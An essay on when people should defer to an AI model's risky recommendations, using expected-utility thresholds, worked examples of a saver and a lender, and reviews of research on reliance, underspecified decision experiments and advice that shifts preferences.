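If 1,000 people each have a 20% chance of error, the standard deviation of the share who err is 1.3 percentage points when their errors are independent and 12.7 points when the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.1. Studies that report only the average quality of advice would not show this difference.

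A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to invest alone, with one common model, with one of several different models, or with a human adviser. Some choices would include an option that is clearly worse whatever a person's attitude to risk, so that choosing it counts as an error. Halfway through, the researchers would correct the model's known bias for some users and withdraw the advice from others, then test everyone again weeks later. The case for a common model would be strong if the correction worked in ordinary conversations, the model's users erred less often, and their errors were hardly more correlated than those of people investing alone. If the errors became much more correlated, or people kept making them after the correction, using several different models would be safer, even if each model erred a little more often.

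## When a person should defer to a model's risky choice

Even a model with unbiased forecasts can recommend a risk that a particular person should refuse. Whether to take a risk depends on how likely the outcomes are and how much each matters to the person choosing. When a model has better information, the person has good reason to accept its probabilities. They can still reject its choice, because better information about the likelihoods doesn't give them the same reason to accept how it weighs the outcomes.

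### The threshold

Suppose a person must choose between a safe option and a risk that will turn out either well or badly. If the chance that it turns out well is p, the risk has an expected utility of p × u(good) + (1 − p) × u(bad). She should take it if this is at least u(safe), which means that

p ≥ (u(safe) − u(bad)) / (u(good) − u(bad)).

The right-hand side is her threshold, the lowest chance of success at which the risk is worth taking. It contains no probabilities, so new information about the chance of success can't change it.

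The saver with $11,000 would end the year with $22,500 if her relative's business did well and $2,500 if it did badly. Her threshold depends on which kind of caution she has. If she weights a chance p of the better outcome by p², then p² has to reach the value given by the formula, so her threshold is the square root of that value.

| How she values the outcomes | Lowest chance of success she should accept |
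|---|---|
| Every dollar matters equally | 42.5% |
| Square-root utility | 55% |
| Every dollar matters equally, with weights of p² | 65% |
| Square-root utility, with weights of p² | 74% |

If she accepted a model's estimate that the business had a 60% chance of doing well, she should buy the share in the first two cases and refuse it in the other two. Being entirely right about the business would therefore not be enough to determine which advice the model should give.

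### How much weight to give the model

Suppose the saver's threshold is 0.7. She thinks the business has a 0.5 chance of doing well, and the model's estimate is 0.8. If she gives the model's estimate a weight of w and her own a weight of 1 − w, her new probability is

0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.8 × w = 0.5 + 0.3w.

This reaches 0.7 only if w is at least two thirds, so she should buy the share only if she trusts the model's estimate at least twice as much as her own. Her brother has the same offer but a threshold of 0.85. He should refuse even if he fully accepts the model's estimate of 0.8, because it is below his threshold.

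The saver can set the weight to the probability that the model's estimate is well founded. If she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the model has real information about businesses like this one, and would otherwise stay at 0.5, her estimate becomes exactly 0.7. The model's track record is better evidence than her impression of it. If only 65% of the businesses it gave an 80% chance did well, she should treat its 0.8 as 0.65 and refuse.

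Averaging is a rule of thumb, and it can go wrong when the two estimates rest on different evidence. Suppose half of all such businesses do well. The saver's knowledge of her relative raises her estimate to 0.6, and the model, which has no information about the relative, estimates 0.8 from the accounts. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1 multiply to 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. An average could not exceed 0.8, but the combined probability is higher than either estimate and just enough for her brother.

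### Replacing one's judgment or adding to it

Philosophers disagree about whether an expert's opinion should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them. Linda Zagzebski defends replacement, which is called preemption. The main argument for it is that if an expert is right more often than you are, mixing your own opinion into the expert's will tend to make you wrong more often. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects preemption for AI systems in favour of a "total evidence" view, on which a system's output is one strong reason among others.

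To see what the track-record argument establishes, suppose a lender and a model disagree about 100 loans, and exactly one of them is right about each. On 50 of the loans, the model has a 90% chance of being right. On the other 50, where the lender knows the borrowers, the model's chance is 40%.

| What the lender does | Times she follows the model | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 0 | 35 |
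| Always follows it | 100 | 65 |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 50 | 50 |
| Follows it except on borrowers she knows | 50 | 75 |

As the preemption view holds, she does better by always following the model than by relying on herself, and interfering at random is worse than not interfering. But she does best if she can recognise the loans she knows more about than the model does. The case for the total evidence view therefore depends on people being able to tell when they know better, and the findings so far are not encouraging. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks.

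Lange makes the view more practical by listing when a person should withhold deference or reconsider it:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or system disagrees.
- The person has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the saver should defer. She might have reason not to defer if the model's record came from large companies and her relative was opening a café, or if she knew that he had already abandoned two businesses. In the second case she could tell the model about those businesses and ask for a new estimate, which Lange also recommends.

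This rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because a person who finds none of the four conditions adopts the system's answer. The rule's weakness is that people may not notice when a condition holds. Lange worries that a system's success will lead users to assume it has already taken their reasons into account, and that they will see few signs when an opaque system has gone wrong.

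*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high predictive accuracy does not make an AI system a genuine expert, and opposes the idea that people are obliged to rely on it. But the saver needs only a reliable probability to apply the threshold rule. People also sensibly rely on thermometers, which have no expertise. The objection matters more when she must judge whether the model is reliable for a new kind of case, because a human expert could explain why the old evidence still applies.

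The most sweeping proposal comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it, a superintelligence's beliefs would be more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. This principle is only about beliefs, so even if a superintelligence knew the exact chance that the business would do well, the saver's brother would still need that chance to be at least 0.85.

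### Why agreement is a poor measure

Researchers often say that people rely on a model appropriately if they follow it when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure this and found no consensus on how to do it. The paper warns that someone who agrees with an accurate model may only be complying with it. The lending example supports this warning, since two of the lenders each follow the model exactly 50 times, but one gets 25 more loans right than the other.

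But complying with the model isn't always a mistake. A lender who can't tell the two kinds of loan apart can do no better than follow the model's advice every time. She will then accept wrong advice on about 35 loans, and the usual definition would count each of these as over-reliance, even though she couldn't have known which ones they were.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. It defines reliance as how often a person follows the model when the two disagree. The baseline is the higher of the person's score alone and the model's score alone, which is 65 in the lending example. The benchmark is the score of someone who always picks whichever of the two is more likely to be right, which is 75.

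Guo and colleagues then divide a person's shortfall into two parts. Suppose the lender follows the model on 70 of the 100 loans, chosen at random, and gets 56 right. The best possible score for someone who follows it 70 times is 71. She therefore gets 4 fewer right because she follows the model too often (reliance loss) and 15 fewer because she follows it on the wrong loans (discrimination loss). Telling her to trust the model less would fix only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

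This distinction changed the interpretation of experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and others, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little from combining their judgments with the AI's.

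In their third reanalysis, participants saw a defendant's profile and an AI system's risk assessment, then estimated the probability that the defendant would be arrested again and chose a yes-or-no prediction. They did better at the probabilities. They did not use a fixed cut-off to turn probabilities into predictions, so a good estimate did not reliably lead to a good choice. A tool that helped people apply a cut-off consistently might therefore improve their choices without improving their estimates.

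### When a decision counts as flawed

A researcher also has to know what a person was trying to achieve before calling their use of a model a mistake. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that an experiment can show a decision to be flawed only if a rational person could have worked out the best choice from what the experimenters told her. She needs to know the options, the possible outcomes, how each combination of option and outcome will be scored, and enough about the probabilities. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that found fault with people's choices, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

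The scoring rule determines how much risk a person should accept. In one example, people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. They gain 0.5 for booking a punctual flight and lose 1 for booking a delayed one. They lose 0.5 for passing up a punctual flight and gain 0.8 for avoiding a delayed one. Under these rules, they should book if the chance of a delay is at most 36%. If both mistakes are penalised equally, they should book if it is at most 50%. Booking at a 40% chance of delay is therefore correct only under the second rule. Only 7 of the 39 studies used the same rule to reward people and to analyse their decisions.

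Hullman and colleagues also insist on judging a decision by the information available at the time. Taking an umbrella when there is a 70% chance of rain isn't a mistake just because the sky stays clear. Similarly, the saver's brother was right to refuse a 0.8 chance even if the business does well, but a study that scored agreement would count his refusal as ignoring correct advice.

They list four places where someone can fall short: her starting beliefs, how she reads the information, how she updates her beliefs, and how she chooses given those beliefs. A model can help with the first three by supplying a good probability. It can help with the fourth only if it knows how she scores the outcomes, and outside a laboratory no one gives her a rule for scoring them.

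### Recommendations that change what people want

The model's advice can change how the saver feels about the outcomes, as well as what she believes. If she ignores a recommendation to choose the safe option and loses her money, she may blame herself more than if nobody had advised her. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this as an extra cost for mistakes that go against the recommendation. They also give institutional examples, such as a doctor who fears a lawsuit or a judge who fears a public outcry after overruling an algorithm.

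Their rule is the same threshold written in terms of losses. Let the loss from wrongly playing safe be 3, or u(good) − u(safe), and the loss from wrongly taking the risk be 7, or u(safe) − u(bad). The threshold is 7/(3 + 7) = 0.7. Now suppose a mistake feels twice as bad when it goes against advice. After a recommendation to take the risk, the loss from wrongly playing safe is 6, and the threshold falls to 7/13, or about 0.54. After a recommendation to play safe, the loss from wrongly taking the risk is 14, and the threshold rises to 14/17, or about 0.82. Someone who puts the chance of success at 0.6 will therefore follow either recommendation.

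This can make advice worse than silence. In one example in McLaughlin and Spiess, a user and a system each privately receive a random number between 0 and 1. The risk turns out badly if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. A system that always gives advice recommends the risk when its number is below one half. A system that sometimes stays silent recommends the risk below one third, caution above two thirds, and otherwise leaves the decision to the user. The table gives the average loss with costs of 3 and 7.

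| | User unaffected by advice | Mistakes against advice feel twice as bad | User always obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Advice every time | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| Advice only when the clue is clear | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Moderate discomfort about ignoring advice does little harm here, because the advice is informative. The user who always obeys ignores her own clue and ends up worse off than with no advice. Silence in the middle cases helps her most, because her clue matters most there. It also helps the unaffected user, because three possible messages give her more information than two.

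That second benefit disappears if the system would otherwise have shown a probability. Hiding a probability near the threshold helps only users who would have treated the number as an instruction, and it harms other users by taking information away. A designer therefore needs evidence that users overreact to a forecast before withholding it.

Experiments suggest that giving less advice can help. Harvard's engineering school describes work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on a system that chose between a full recommendation, a partial explanation and no answer, based on the person's skill, how much they enjoyed thinking and how confident the AI was. In two experiments, 316 and 964 people chose exercise plans for fictional patients. They made better decisions with the version trained to maximise accuracy than when they always got a recommendation and an explanation. But the benefit may have come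 from making people think harder, and the experiments don't show that recommendations had changed what anyone wanted.

McLaughlin and Spiess leave the extra discomfort out of their measure of welfare. That is reasonable for a judge who protects his reputation to the detriment of a defendant, but less clearly so for the saver. If she would feel worse about losing money after ignoring advice, that feeling is part of the loss for her, as in the regret defence of the Allais choices. But the system created the regret, so its designer can't use that regret to justify the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess also note that when the designer and the user want different things, overreacting to advice can improve decisions by the designer's standard. If the designer is a bank selling accounts, this is a reason for the user to be more careful.

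### Advice without a probability

A model that recommends buying the share without giving its probability of success has compared that probability with a threshold the saver can't see. If the threshold is the risk-neutral 0.425, the probability could be 0.45 or 0.95, so she can't tell whether it meets her own threshold of 0.7.

She can still learn something from the model's recommendation if she trusts its probabilities and knows whether it is bolder or more cautious than she is. If a bolder model recommends refusing the risk, she should refuse, because the chance of success is below the model's threshold and hers is higher. If a more cautious model recommends taking the risk, she should take it. If a bolder model recommends taking it or a more cautious model recommends refusing, she needs to know the probability.

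A single probability also leaves out how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the model's evidence is compatible with any chance of success between 0.6 and 0.9, and it reports 0.8. The uncertainty doesn't affect the choice of someone with a threshold of 0.55, who would accept the risk anywhere in that range, or someone with a threshold of 0.95, who would refuse it. But it matters to the saver, whose threshold of 0.7 falls inside the range. If she judges the risk by its lowest plausible chance of success, as many people do with the Ellsberg urn, she will refuse. If she sees only the 0.8, she can't apply that rule and would accept. Reasoning models may leave out the range in this way when they estimate the odds from a short list of past results.

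### People who don't know their threshold

Few people could say that their threshold for a business investment is 0.7. But the saver could say whether she would buy the share if its chance of doing well were 60%, then 90%, and the model can use further questions to narrow the gap. Her answers reflect diminishing returns and a wish for safety together, so this method, unlike estimating her utility function, doesn't require working out which kind of caution she has or whether either is a bias.

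A rough threshold is often enough. If she would refuse at 60% and accept at 90%, she can refuse when the forecast is 50% and accept when it is 95%. If the forecast is 80%, it makes sense to ask what she would do with the money and what she would have to give up. She should answer before she sees the forecast, since a recommendation can change her threshold. If her answer depends on how the model describes the outcomes, she has a range instead of a single threshold, and the model should tell her so.

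For some choices, no amount of questioning will produce a precise threshold. Villiger divides choices into easy, hard and transformative ones to find out where AI can help. In an easy choice, a person can rank the options by how much she expects to value them, even if it takes some thought. AI can help by improving her probabilities and finding options or outcomes she had missed. The saver, for instance, may not have considered buying half the share for $5,500. She would then have an even chance of ending the year with $16,750 or $6,750. Under square-root utility, her expected utility would be 105.8, compared with 104.9 for keeping all her money. She would be right to reject the whole share but buy half of it, and she wouldn't have to defer to anyone else's attitude to risk.

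### Options on a par

In a hard choice, neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a physician, which serves helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which serves the pursuit of truth. As with Thoma's flat-hunter, there may be no fact about which value matters more to the person choosing.

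The problem remains when the choice involves risk. Suppose she can keep a secure medical post or take a chance on an academic career. She needs some minimum chance of academic success to justify leaving medicine, and any minimum from 0.6 to 0.85 would fit her values equally well. If a model estimates her chance at 0.4, she should stay, and if it estimates 0.95, she should leave. At 0.75, even a perfect estimate doesn't determine what she should do.

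Chang thinks a person can settle a choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Villiger thinks a conversation with a model can help with this, even if the model's text supplies the reason, as long as the person recognises the reason and adopts it. A person who asks the model to choose and goes along with its answer hasn't made a commitment, because they have no reason of their own. At most they have used the model like a coin toss, which is harmless if they know they are doing so.

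Such cases are hard for a model to detect from behaviour alone. Someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, as if she had always preferred it, while someone who drifts between them will look indifferent. So a model that infers a person's threshold from past choices may output a precise number where the person still has a decision to make. Villiger suggests programming systems to flag possible parity when the options serve different kinds of values and several accounts of the person's preferences fit the data equally well.

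### Choices that change the chooser

The threshold rule fails more completely when a person can't know what an outcome would be worth to her. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and may also change what she values. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Someone without children can learn the chance of a healthy pregnancy, but on Paul's view she can't know how much she would value being a parent.

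A model might try to predict a prospective parent's utility from other people's reports, but Villiger points out that this is much harder than predicting a probability. A forecast of 0.8 means the same to everyone, but utilities have no common zero or unit, so she can't interpret another parent's utility of 50 unless she can match points on the two scales. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to compare, though people may use the words differently.

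Personal data doesn't fully solve this. Some bioethicists have proposed a predictor that would use an incapacitated patient's emails and social media posts to infer which treatment the patient would want. Villiger objects that such data are informative only when combined with a generalisation, for example that people who watch more videos of babies value parenthood more. The prediction then reflects what similar people valued rather than the person's own values about something she has never experienced.

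This is a stronger argument against letting the prediction decide than against using it at all. If nine in ten people much like her were glad they had chosen an option, that is some evidence that she would be too, just as other diners' reviews are some evidence about a dish she has never tasted. But even an accurate prediction can't settle how much weight she should give her future values against her present ones. Suppose the saver's threshold for putting her money into a business is 0.7 today, but after a year of running one she would care less about security and her threshold would be 0.5. If the chance of success is 0.6, she should refuse by her present values and accept by her future ones.

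### Conditions to check

A user has good reason to take a risk on the strength of a model's forecast if these conditions hold:

- She named the lowest chance of success she would accept before she saw the forecast, and she would give the same answer if the outcomes were described differently.
- The model has a record on similar questions, and its past forecasts of 80% came true about 80% of the time.
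- She has told the model anything important that it might not know, and no equally reliable source disagrees.
- The whole plausible range of probabilities is above her threshold, or she is willing to go by the middle of it.
- She can picture the bad outcome well enough to say how much it would matter to her, and expects to judge it in much the same way afterwards.

If the last condition fails, she can still use the forecast, but she has to make the choice herself. If she can't check the model's record, she should give its estimate less weight, and in the saver's case, any probability below two thirds means she should keep her money.

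A designer can test whether recommendations shift users' thresholds by asking a random half of users for their threshold before they see a recommendation and the other half afterwards. If the second group gives lower thresholds when the model recommends the risk and higher ones when it recommends caution, the advice is changing what people will accept, and the designer should show the probability without a recommendation. The designer can also score each decision against the threshold the user gave beforehand and the best probability available at the time. By that score, the saver's brother made no mistake when he refused a 0.8 chance.
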